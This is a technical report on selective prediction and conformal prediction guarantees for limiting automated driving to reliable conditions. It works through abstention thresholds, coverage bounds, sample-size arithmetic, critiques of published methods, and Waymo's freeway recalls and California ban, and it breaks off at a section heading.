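# Selective Prediction and Conformal Guarantees for Limiting Automated Driving to Reliable Regions

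## Operating domains, abstention and prediction sets

An automated driving system steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle without a human at the controls, for all or part of a journey. It uses neural networks trained on recorded examples for much of this work, such as finding pedestrians in camera images and forecasting where a cyclist will be in three seconds. These networks can be very accurate on inputs that resemble their training data and still fail on others. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute these failures to hard training problems, differences between the training data and the conditions a system meets in use, and the models' lack of robustness.

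Nobody has removed the fragility, so developers limit where their vehicles drive. They then need statistical evidence that the models work well enough inside those limits. Two families of methods provide part of that evidence, with a mathematical guarantee. Selective prediction lets a model decline some inputs and bounds its error on the rest. Conformal prediction puts a margin around each output, wide enough to contain the truth with a stated probability. Both guarantees are averages, so their value depends heavily on what they average over.

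### The operational design domain and the fallback

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) consists of the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International, and covers weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road and traffic. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never defines "operating condition", and redefines the ODD using sets. In this account, the operational domain is everything that a vehicle's surroundings could contain, described by attributes such as road type, and the ODD is the subset in which a particular system can operate safely by design.

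Shakeri's example is a domain defined by three statements: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. The vehicle is inside its domain when all three are true, which an onboard monitor can check as it drives. When one becomes false, the vehicle must not rely on its normal driving function and needs a fallback, such as slowing down, switching to a more cautious controller or stopping somewhere safe. Engineers call the last resort a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some systems instead issue a "transition demand", asking a human to take over. All of these carry some danger. For example, a car that stops in a live motorway lane creates a new hazard, so falling back too readily is also unsafe.

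A domain written as a list is useful because people can read it and a regulator can approve it. For example, in a letter to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, describes an enlarged ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025. Most of the enlargement is new territory, including San Diego and Sacramento. But a list's usefulness depends on which attributes it includes. Shakeri points out that one standard may include the type of asphalt, because it affects handling, while another omits it as too fine a detail. Similarly, the condition "the road is a motorway" does not distinguish a motorway with a closed lane from one without.

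The alternative is to define the domain from measurements. Engineers collect labelled drives in many conditions, run the perception and forecasting models on them, and admit the conditions in which the error stays below a chosen limit. The resulting boundary may be one that no one would have thought to write down. For example, a camera system might work in heavy rain at noon but fail in light rain at dusk. This approach requires enough labelled examples of every condition to estimate an error rate, and the estimate is itself uncertain. The measurements also go out of date because, as Shakeri observes, an ODD is specific to one system and changes whenever the system's sensors or design change. Engineers can combine the two approaches by using a written list as the outer limit and measured performance to decide which conditions to admit within it.

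### A domain narrowed after failures

Operating domains also shrink after vehicles fail on the road. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and has since had to scale them back repeatedly, each time because of road works.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes how the company twice restricted its cars' freeway driving. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway operation, and updated their software in the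 second half of June. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. A Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's later recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, Sataua reported, but continued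 to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The freeway ban was still in force at the end of November. Waymo had filed a new recall on the 19th, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. On 30 November, Rivers described the interim remedy for the fleet of 4,488 vehicles as simply keeping them off freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV has set no timetable for its review. A spokesman said in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that Waymo must show "effective corrective actions" before the department lifts the ban, a phrase that specifies neither an error rate nor the conditions under which to measure one.

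The state excluded all freeways, although the problem was closed lanes. A narrower rule such as "freeways without closed lanes" would have been hard to enforce, because Waymo's own account of the May events includes cars "failing to recognize the construction zone". A vehicle can avoid a condition only if something, on board or off it, detects that condition. Planned closures can be mapped, and Waymo's summer remedy included better identification of them, but cones that a crew put out an hour ago may not be on any map. A second cause, according to the filing, was that the software sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards over the construction zone. A guarantee about perception would not have prevented this, because the fault was in decision-making.

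### Selective prediction

A selective predictor is a model paired with a rule that either accepts an input, in which case the model answers, or declines it, in which case the model abstains. The commonest kind of rule compares a confidence number with a threshold. Two quantities describe the result. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that the predictor answers. The selective risk is the average error on those inputs only:

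selective risk = (average of error × accepted) / (acceptance rate),

where "accepted" is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a declined one.

Suppose a classifier judges whether a pedestrian is present in each of ten camera images. Sort the images from the one on which it is most confident to the one on which it is least, and suppose that it is wrong on the fifth, the eighth and the tenth. Different thresholds then give:

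| Images answered | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| top 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| top 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| top 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. Declining the three least confident images halves the error rate. Declining two more raises it from 14% to 20%, because the model was right about those two and its confident mistake on the fifth image still counts. Abstention helps only to the extent that errors rank lowest in confidence, and a model that is confidently wrong about a scene will answer when it should abstain.

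Neither selective risk nor coverage, the share of inputs accepted, means much alone. A predictor that declines almost every input can have a very low selective risk. In a vehicle, though, each declined input may trigger the fallback, so a car that accepted only 40% of its images could hardly drive.

The 0% in the bottom row is also not a guarantee. If the true error rate on such images were 30%, four correct answers in a row would still occur about one time in four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). Choosing that threshold because it did well on these ten images also biases the measured error rate downward. Bounding the true selective risk requires more data and a correction for the search over thresholds.

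### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an answer for every input and indicates how far off that answer might be. Lindemann and colleagues credit Shafer and Vovk with introducing it. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model, a choice of tolerable failure probability α, and a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training. The model might, for example, forecast where a pedestrian will be in three seconds.

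1. Hold out n cases in which the pedestrian's actual position is on record.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the outcome fits the prediction. The natural choice here is the distance in metres between the forecast and the actual position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the margin.
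4. For each new pedestrian, draw a circle around the forecast with the margin as its radius.

The disc is a prediction set, a region meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 1.4 metres, the disc has a radius of 1.4 metres, and the next pedestrian will be inside it with a probability of at least 90%.

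The same method works for labels. Suppose the score is 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label, and calibration returns a threshold of 0.7. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives an image probabilities of 55% for cyclist, 35% for pedestrian and 10% for motorcyclist, the set is {cyclist, pedestrian}.

The proof uses the rank of the new case's score among 100 scores, its own and the 99 calibration scores. We assume for now that no two are equal. If the new case is the same sort of thing as the calibration cases, its score has a probability of 1/100 of taking each rank from smallest to largest. The disc contains the pedestrian exactly when the new score is no larger than the margin, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. In that case, at most 89 calibration scores lie below the new score, so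 it ranks among the lowest 90. If it is larger than the margin, at least 90 lie below it, so it does not. The probability that the disc contains the pedestrian is therefore 90/100.

In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and the rounding up in step 3 makes this at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise it. Lindemann and colleagues also give an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when the scores have a continuous joint distribution. For 99 cases that bound is 91%, so the method does not achieve its guarantee by using a much larger margin than it needs.

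The "+ 1" matters most when there are few calibration cases. With ten cases, the formula sets the 90% margin at the tenth smallest score, which gives 91% coverage by the rank argument. The ninth smallest score would give only 9/11, or 82%. With eight cases, the formula requires a ninth score, which does not exist, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% guarantee, 99 for a 99% guarantee, and 999 for a 99.9% guarantee.

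The margin's validity comes from the ranks of the scores and does not depend on the quality of the model. Even a forecaster that always predicts "the pedestrian stays put" gets a valid margin. But its poor predictions produce large scores and therefore a large margin, and a vehicle that has to keep clear of so wide a disc may not be able to get down the street.

### Exchangeability

The key assumption is that the new score is equally likely to take any rank. This is formally called exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. If each score were written on a card and the cards were shuffled, nobody would have any grounds for guessing which card was new.

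Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy the exchangeability assumption, as do some dependent draws, such as drives picked at random without replacement from a single archive. Many ordinary engineering practices violate it. Scores from the training data tend to be too small because the model has already fitted those cases, so the calibration set has to be separate. Calibrating in a Phoenix summer and driving in a Detroit winter also breaks the assumption. Some methods keep part of the guarantee under such a distribution shift, but need a wider margin.

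A software update has the same effect because it changes the model, and the old scores came from the previous one. In Sataua's article, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a related worry about Waymo's safety statistics. He said the software and vehicles change so constantly that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

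In work on conformal prediction, "coverage" is the probability that a prediction set contains the truth, while in work on selective prediction it is the share of inputs that the model answers. A conformal method with 90% coverage always gives a prediction set, which contains the truth nine times in ten. A selective model with 90% coverage abstains on one input in ten, and the figure does not measure how often its answers to the rest are right. This report uses "acceptance rate" for the share of answered inputs and keeps "coverage" for prediction sets, except in the term "risk-coverage curve", which is too well established to change.

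A designer might combine abstention with prediction sets by letting the car proceed when the set holds a single label and triggering the fallback when it holds several. Coverage of 90% over all images need not hold for the images on which the car proceeds. For example, 900 of 1,000 sets might contain the true label, and 500 of the 1,000 might hold a single label. If all 100 misses are among those 500, coverage is only 80% where the car relies on the model.

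### What a guarantee has to specify

A percentage by itself guarantees nothing that anyone could check. It needs an event, a population and a unit of counting.

The guarantee bounds the probability of a specific event, such as "the disc contains the pedestrian's position in three seconds" or "the detector misses a pedestrian". Neither event is the same as a collision, since a missed pedestrian on the far pavement may have no consequences, and a car can detect everyone correctly and still choose a bad path.

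The conformal guarantee above is marginal, which means that its probability is an average over the whole population of conditions from which the data come. Coverage of 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog averages 90% if a tenth of the driving is in fog. Only conditional coverage, a stricter requirement, would rule that out. Waymo's record shows how much an average can differ from one part of it. The company says in Sataua's article that its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, but the DMV called its freeway driving an imminent hazard. Both statements can be true, because Waymo's figure covers injury-causing crashes across all its driving, whereas the DMV was looking at entries into active freeway work zones, from which the company reports no injuries or collisions.

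The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, which is easier to overlook. Some batches of 99 cases will give a margin that is somewhat too small, and others one that is too large. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage from a particular batch varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, or about 1 point with 999 cases. An engineer has one batch and will use its margin for months. Lindemann and colleagues therefore distinguish marginal guarantees from "calibration conditional" ones, which hold with high probability for the batch actually in use.

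A detection rate can be measured per camera frame, per object or per drive, and the choice can change what the number means. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 99% of the frames in which they appear, and each pedestrian is in view for 30 frames. If the misses are independent, about a quarter of pedestrians go undetected in at least one frame (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%), and practically none go undetected in all 30. If the misses cluster, the detector may miss one pedestrian in a hundred in all 30 frames. The per-frame rate is 99% in both cases, but clustered misses are much more dangerous. They are also more plausible when dark clothing or an unusual posture causes the miss, since neither changes from one frame to the next.

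Clustering affects the calibration set as well. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive share the same street, light and weather, so they are not exchangeable with a frame from a later drive elsewhere. One sound remedy is to treat each drive as a single calibration point and give it one score, such as its worst forecast error. The guarantee then covers whole drives, which is closer to what a passenger cares about, but the calibration sample size n is now the number of drives, so a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 of them.

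## A guaranteed error rate on the inputs a model accepts

### Chow's rule

The oldest formal rule for abstaining comes from Chao K. Chow, who in 1957 was working on machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine abstains when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If all errors cost the same, this is a threshold on probability. A machine that gives its preferred label a probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should answer only when

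(1 − p) × (cost of an error) ≤ (cost of abstaining).

If an error costs 50 times as much as a fallback, the machine should answer only when p is at least 98%.

Some driving errors are worse than others. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to abstaining and triggering a fallback, 5 to braking for a pedestrian who is not there, and 1,000 to driving on when one is there. If a pedestrian is present with probability q, the expected loss is 1,000q for answering "clear" and 5(1 − q) for answering "pedestrian". The expected loss is therefore lowest for "clear" when q is below 0.1%, for "pedestrian" when q is above 80%, and for abstaining in between.

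The rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities and the costs are right. A network that outputs 98% may not be right 98% of the time, and there is no agreed cost for missing a pedestrian. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem of setting costs with an autopilot that can disengage. They start instead from the highest tolerable error rate on accepted inputs, which is easier for an engineer to state, and look for the rule that meets it while accepting as many inputs as possible.

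### Selection with guaranteed risk

Their algorithm needs a trained classifier, a confidence score for each input, m labelled examples not used to train the classifier, a target error rate, and a maximum acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. It works as follows.

1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold. Count the examples at or above it, and the errors among them.
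3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more. Otherwise raise it. Each trial halves the range that remains, so the search ends after about log₂ m trials.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the classifier got e of the n accepted examples wrong, the bound is the value of b that solves

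Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n independent cases when the true error rate is b. It falls as b rises, and the solution is the error rate at which a result this good would occur with probability δ. For example, 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases give an observed rate of 1%, but with δ = 0.001 the bound is about 2.4%. With 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the observed rate is the same but the bound drops to about 1.35%.

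Each threshold tried is another chance for the error bound to fail, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of trials. A sample of 25,000 examples takes 15 trials. With δ = 0.001, each trial gets a failure probability of 0.001/15, and the chance that any of the 15 bounds fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.001.

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) tested such a correction with a simulated robot hand. They compared 20 plans for turning over an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each plan 30 times, computed an upper bound on its cost that should hold with 80% probability, and picked the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan held less than 80% of the time, while the corrected bound met its target.

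The weak point in Geifman and El-Yaniv's correction is that their proof, which is only a sketch, treats each threshold as fixed in advance. But the search takes its thresholds from the sample and moves up or down according to the errors it has just counted, so there are many more than 15 thresholds it could have tried. It is safer to choose the threshold on one set of labelled examples and compute the bound once, with no correction, on another.

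### The ImageNet result

The paper's best-known result is on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Under the "top-5" measure, a classifier is right if the true category is among its five guesses. With ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the algorithm accepted 59.4% of the photographs for a target error of 2%, at a stated confidence of 99.9%. On the half of the data kept for testing, the error on accepted photographs was 1.9%. With VGG-16, an older network, the algorithm accepted 53.5% for the same target. When ResNet-50 was allowed only one guess, the algorithm had to decline about three quarters of the photographs to reach 2% error.

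These networks are long out of date, and a current one would accept far more inputs at the same error rate. The guarantee holds for any network and any confidence number, but a poor confidence number lowers the acceptance rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence numbers, the network's highest output probability and the variation in its output when random parts of its last layer are switched off. When the network accepted 60% of images and had one guess for each, the error rate was 10% with the output probability and more than 20% with the variation. These results are from ImageNet and do not establish how well either number would rank errors on driving data.

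The paper's bounds are also tighter than its formula allows. In the 2% case, the algorithm accepted about 14,850 of some 25,000 photographs and got about 269 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.81%. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the expected number of errors would be 297, and 269 or fewer would occur about one time in twenty, so the result supports a 2% bound with roughly 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the formula gives a bound of about 2.2%, or 2.3% after the correction for 15 trials. The practical difference is small, and the test error stayed below the paper's bound in all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target. However, the paper overstates its confidence level, which matters in a safety case because that level is part of the claim.

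### How many cases a rare failure takes

The arithmetic is simplest for one fixed threshold and a sample without any errors. The binomial sum then has a single term, (1 − b)ⁿ, and the number of accepted cases needed is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − b).

Showing with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 0.001 takes at least ln(0.001)/ln(0.999) samples, which rounds up to 6,905. Vincent and colleagues use the same formula to find the smallest number of simulated runs from which their method can certify a robot as safe.

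| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases at 95% confidence | Error-free cases at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly little extra data, but guaranteeing a tenfold lower error rate takes ten times as much. A single error among the accepted cases raises the number required from 6,905 to about 9,200. Only accepted cases count, so a model that accepts 60% of its inputs needs about 11,500 labelled inputs to reach 6,905. The cases must also be independent, so successive frames from one drive can't be counted as separate cases.

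With n calibration cases, conformal prediction also cannot guarantee a failure probability below 1/(n + 1) without an infinite margin. For 1,000 cases, that limit is about 0.1%.

Crashes are far rarer than that. The United States has a little more than one traffic death per 100 million vehicle miles. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a fleet's rate is below one per 100 million miles would take about 690 million miles without a death, about 2.5 times the driverless mileage behind Waymo's crash statistics. By contrast, a camera system that processes ten frames a second and errs on one frame in 1,000 makes 36 errors an hour, most of them harmless. A guaranteed error rate of 0.1% is therefore useful evidence about a perception model, but any claim about crash rates also requires a separate argument about how perception errors lead to crashes.

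### Prediction sets on accepted inputs

Selection also weakens conformal guarantees, as the earlier example of single-label sets showed. If 100 of 1,000 prediction sets omit the true label, and a rule accepts 600 inputs that include all 100 of these misses, coverage falls from 90% on all inputs to 83% (500/600) on the accepted ones.

If prediction sets miss with probability at most α and the rule accepts a share a of inputs, coverage on accepted inputs is at least 1 − α/a. A crude remedy is therefore to use sets with higher overall coverage. For a rule known to accept 60% of inputs, sets with 94% coverage guarantee at least 90% on the accepted ones, since 1 − 0.06/0.6 = 0.9. But this lower bound falls quickly as the rule accepts fewer inputs. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the sets should have missed only 1% of the time.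 Among the compounds whose prediction set contained the single label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. If the sets did miss only 1% overall, those compounds made up at most about one in thirty of the total.

A better remedy is to set the acceptance rule first, using other data, and then calibrate only on the cases it accepts. Suppose the rule accepts 600 of 1,000 calibration cases. The 90% margin is then the 541st smallest of those 600 scores, because 601 × 0.9 rounds up to 541. An accepted new input is exchangeable with the accepted calibration cases, so the rank argument still holds, and coverage on accepted inputs is at least 90%. The calibration set is smaller, but the margin may even shrink if the rule has removed the hard cases.

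This remedy assumes that the acceptance rule does not depend on the calibration data. Jin and Ren give a method for when it does. For each calibration case, the method swaps that case with the new input and reruns the rule. If the rule accepts the calibration case in the new input's place, the case joins a "reference set", and the margin is computed from the scores in that set alone. Given that the rule has accepted the new input, the new input and the reference cases are exchangeable. The method works for any acceptance rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration cases.

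For many rules, the swap test gives the same result as simple filtering. Suppose a car accepts an image if the model's confidence is above the 40th percentile of confidences in the calibration set. That threshold depends on the calibration confidences but not the labels. Jin and Ren prove that the reference set is then just the calibration cases above the threshold. The same is true of a rule that accepts the K images with the highest confidence in a batch.

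Rules that use the labels, such as "proceed when the prediction set holds a single label", are harder. Whether a label enters the set depends on a threshold, which is one of the ranked calibration scores, and each of those scores depends on a true label. Swapping the new input in and a calibration case out can move the threshold up or down by one rank, which may change the cases that the rule accepts. The new input's label is also unknown, so in principle the method has to try every possible label. Jin and Ren provide a shortcut that uses only the threshold and its two neighbours in the ranking, but the resulting set is slightly larger. With 1,000 calibration cases, neighbouring scores tend to be close together, so simple filtering will usually be nearly right. A designer with enough data can avoid the problem by choosing the rule on one batch and calibrating on another.

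Some papers instead bound the "false coverage rate", the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the truth. This is of little use to a car that handles one input at a time, because the share counts as zero whenever the car abstains. As Jin and Ren point out, any ordinary 90% prediction set therefore already has a false coverage rate of at most 10%. This holds even if the sets often miss the truth on the inputs the car accepts.

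### A dual-threshold method for perception

*Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that combines abstention with prediction sets for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. The method computes two thresholds from the calibration scores. The usual conformal threshold determines which labels enter the prediction set. The abstention threshold is chosen to maximize the share of inputs on which the system abstains when it should, minus the share on which it abstains when it should answer.

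They tested the method on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional object models. ModelNet40 stood in for data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. None of these is a driving dataset. To imitate bad conditions, they added rain, fog, snow and motion blur at increasing strength.

The abstention rate generally rose as conditions got worse. On CIFAR-100 with motion blur, it rose from 27% to 58%, and on ModelNet40 it reached 46% in heavy rain. On ImageNet it was about 50% across all conditions and peaked at 63.4% in rain, so a car that abstained this often would spend at least half its time in fallback. The average size of the prediction sets on ImageNet also grew, from 8.8 labels to 21.1.

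Coverage was less steady than Kumar and colleagues suggest in their summary, which describes it as consistently above 90%. On ImageNet in fog it stayed between 90.0% and 91.1%, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 92.3% to 77.2% as motion blur increased. For ModelNet40, they claim only that it stayed above 84.5%. The conformal guarantee does not apply to blur that is missing from the calibration set.

Even where the guarantee applies, it limits the error rate over all inputs, not over the accepted ones. If both published figures for the blurred CIFAR-100 images refer to the heaviest blur, the system accepted 42% of images, and the prediction sets missed the true label on 22.8% of all images. Coverage on the accepted images could then be anywhere from 46%, if they included every miss, to 100%, if the system abstained on every miss. Anyone using such a system in a car would need to know which extreme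 is closer to the truth, but the published figures are compatible with both.

Kumar and colleagues report that abstention separates good inputs from bad ones very well. They measure the probability that an input on which the system should abstain ranks above one on which it should not. In heavy rain, this probability was 0.995 on ImageNet and 0.837 on CIFAR-100. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not define when the system "should" abstain. The abstention rule is also incomplete. It compares a label's score with the threshold, but the true label is unknown when the system is running, and the paper does not specify which label to use instead. If it is the model's predicted label, the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold.

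Kumar and colleagues compute both thresholds from the same calibration set. They could fix the design without much trouble by setting the abstention threshold on separate data and computing the conformal threshold from accepted cases only. The 90% guarantee would then apply to the images the car relies on, at least in conditions like those of the calibration set.

### The calibration set in hand

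Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee applies to the threshold the engineer will use, and it fails with probability at most δ. The usual conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this average suits someone who constantly recalibrates with fresh data, whereas a hospital calibrates once and uses the result on many patients.

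*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for how coverage varies between calibration sets. If the cases are independent, the scores are continuous, and the margin is the k-th smallest of n scores, then coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For n = 1,000 and a 90% target, k is 901, which gives Beta(901, 100). The mean coverage is 90.0%. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, and nearly half give less than 90%.

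The spread is much wider with few calibration cases. Kladny and colleagues measured it using a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, with a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated on 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. The formula predicts 20%, because the margin is the largest of the ten scores and the probability that it covers less than 85% of cases is 0.85¹⁰. With 200 images, such shortfalls almost disappeared. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that split conformal prediction comes close to its target with high probability for the calibration set used.

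An engineer who wants more confidence that coverage is at least 90% can use a larger margin. With 1,000 calibration cases, taking the 929th smallest score instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage with 99.9% confidence. This follows from the same binomial sum as before. If the true miss rate were 10%, the probability of 71 or fewer misses in 1,000 cases would be just under 0.001.

The two guarantees differ most for rare failures. With 999 calibration cases, using the largest score as the margin guarantees at least 99.9% coverage on average. But the probability that this margin covers less than 99.9% of new cases is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. Reducing that probability to one in 1,000 takes 6,905 calibration cases, the same number as for an error rate, because the calculation is the same.

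Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025) point out in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction* that the share of misses in a batch of new cases can also fluctuate strongly around its average. The miss rate over a month of driving could therefore exceed the target even if the margin is sound.

### A dispute over safety proofs

Guarantees for the calibration set in hand are also used in proofs that whole control systems are safe, and this use is disputed. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use a neural network to estimate the states from which a vehicle can no longer avoid a collision. The network makes mistakes, so they check it by simulation. In an example with three cars, they draw random starting states from the region that the network rates as safe, simulate each one, and count the collisions.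 One of their theorems then bounds the unsafe share of the region with the binomial sum. By tolerating a few collisions, they enlarged the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81 in volume, while certified safety fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. They also present a conformal version, which they describe as equivalent.

Vincent and colleagues bound a robot's probability of failure in a similar way. They call their result analogous to the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 for estimating a proportion.

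In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that both groups misread the conformal theorem, and that a third paper building on Lin and Bansal's repeats the mistake. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the prediction set contains a new case with probability at least 1 − E, where E is the permitted miss rate. A safety engineer instead wants a limit on the failure probability itself, which Coppola and Mazo call b.

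The coverage theorem can hold even for a very unsafe system when every simulated run is either a success or a failure. Only two prediction sets are then possible in the paper's setting: {success} and {success, failure}. The larger set contains every outcome, so its coverage is always 100%, but it is useless. The theorem holds as long as the method produces this set often enough.

Coppola and Mazo illustrate this with two calibration runs. At the level they choose, the prediction set is {success} unless both runs fail, and the theorem holds with confidence E². Suppose that E is 0.9 and the system fails 95% of the time. The theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 10% with a probability of at least 81%. This guarantee holds because both runs fail with probability 0.95², or about 90%, and the set is then {success, failure}, which has 100% coverage. If one run succeeds and the other fails,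 the set is {success}, which has only 5% coverage. An engineer who saw this result would be wrong to conclude, with 81% confidence, that the system fails at most 90% of the time.

They also object that the theorem requires both E and the significance level of the set to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, whereas Lin and Bansal compute them from the failures they observe. They advise dropping the conformal theorem for this purpose and using a binomial interval such as Clopper–Pearson.

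Coppola and Mazo are right about what the theorem states and that the binomial interval is the better tool, but their example is less damaging than it looks. A confidence statement is allowed to be wrong in a certain share of samples. An engineer who concludes that the failure probability is at most 90% unless both runs fail will be wrong about 10% of the time in this example, which is within the 19% allowed by the stated confidence of 81%. More generally, if the true failure probability is above E, the theorem implies that the set {success} appears with probability at most δ. Certifying the system only when that set appears is therefore a valid test, provided the engineer has fixed E in advance.

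Computing the limit from the observed failures requires a further step that comes from the Clopper–Pearson argument, not the conformal theorem. This step gives the binomial formula that Lin and Bansal already use in their other theorem and that Vincent and colleagues use for failure probabilities, so the criticism changes the justification for these bounds but not their values. Neither group appears to have published a reply.

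Lin and Bansal compare many candidate regions and may pick the best, which makes it more likely that the chosen region's bound fails. This hardly matters in their case because they set the probability that a bound fails at 10⁻¹⁶, so even a correction for a million candidates would leave it at 10⁻¹⁰. A more serious concern is the simulator. Vincent and colleagues assume that theirs reproduces the real system's random behaviour exactly, which they acknowledge is never quite true. If the simulator leaves out a kind of failure, more simulated runs can't make up for it.

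## Abstention tested on driving data from other cities and bad weather

The ImageNet results do not show how well confidence scores rank a driving model's errors, especially in places and weather missing from its training data. Two sets of experiments on recorded driving test this, one on forecasting where other vehicles will go and the other on labelling street scenes.

### The Shifts motion dataset

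*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes that the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded in six locations, three seasons and four kinds of weather. A model receives the first 5 seconds of a scene and must forecast the paths of the surrounding vehicles over the next 5.

The models were trained only on 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The test set combines 26,865 more dry scenes from Moscow (the "in-distribution" data) with 9,939 scenes from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv in all weathers (the "shifted" data). Because the shifted data changes both the city and the weather, and the split includes no rainy scenes from Moscow, a higher overall error on the shifted data could be due to the city, the weather or both.

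The scenes are also not a random sample of driving. Yandex took more scenes where its own forecaster made mistakes and more from places where its fleet seldom drove. It removed scenes in which an onboard system failed or the perception software produced physically impossible results. The models receive a map and a list of tracked positions and speeds instead of camera images, so rain affects them only through people's driving and through tracking errors. Shifts tests forecasting and would not include a car with a blinded camera.

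### From an ensemble to an uncertainty score

The baseline forecaster is an ensemble of five neural networks that differ in their random starting points. Malinin and colleagues compute its uncertainty about one vehicle as follows.

1. Each network proposes ten possible paths, which makes 50.
2. Every network gives each of the 50 paths a log-probability, which is higher for paths that the network rates as more plausible.
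3. Average the five log-probabilities of each path, and keep the five paths with the highest averages.
4. Average those five values and reverse the sign.

Disagreement raises the score because a path that one network favours gets a low log-probability from the others. But the score is also high when all five networks agree that the vehicle could take many different paths. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average, which penalizes disagreement directly, made little difference.

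### Reading a retention curve

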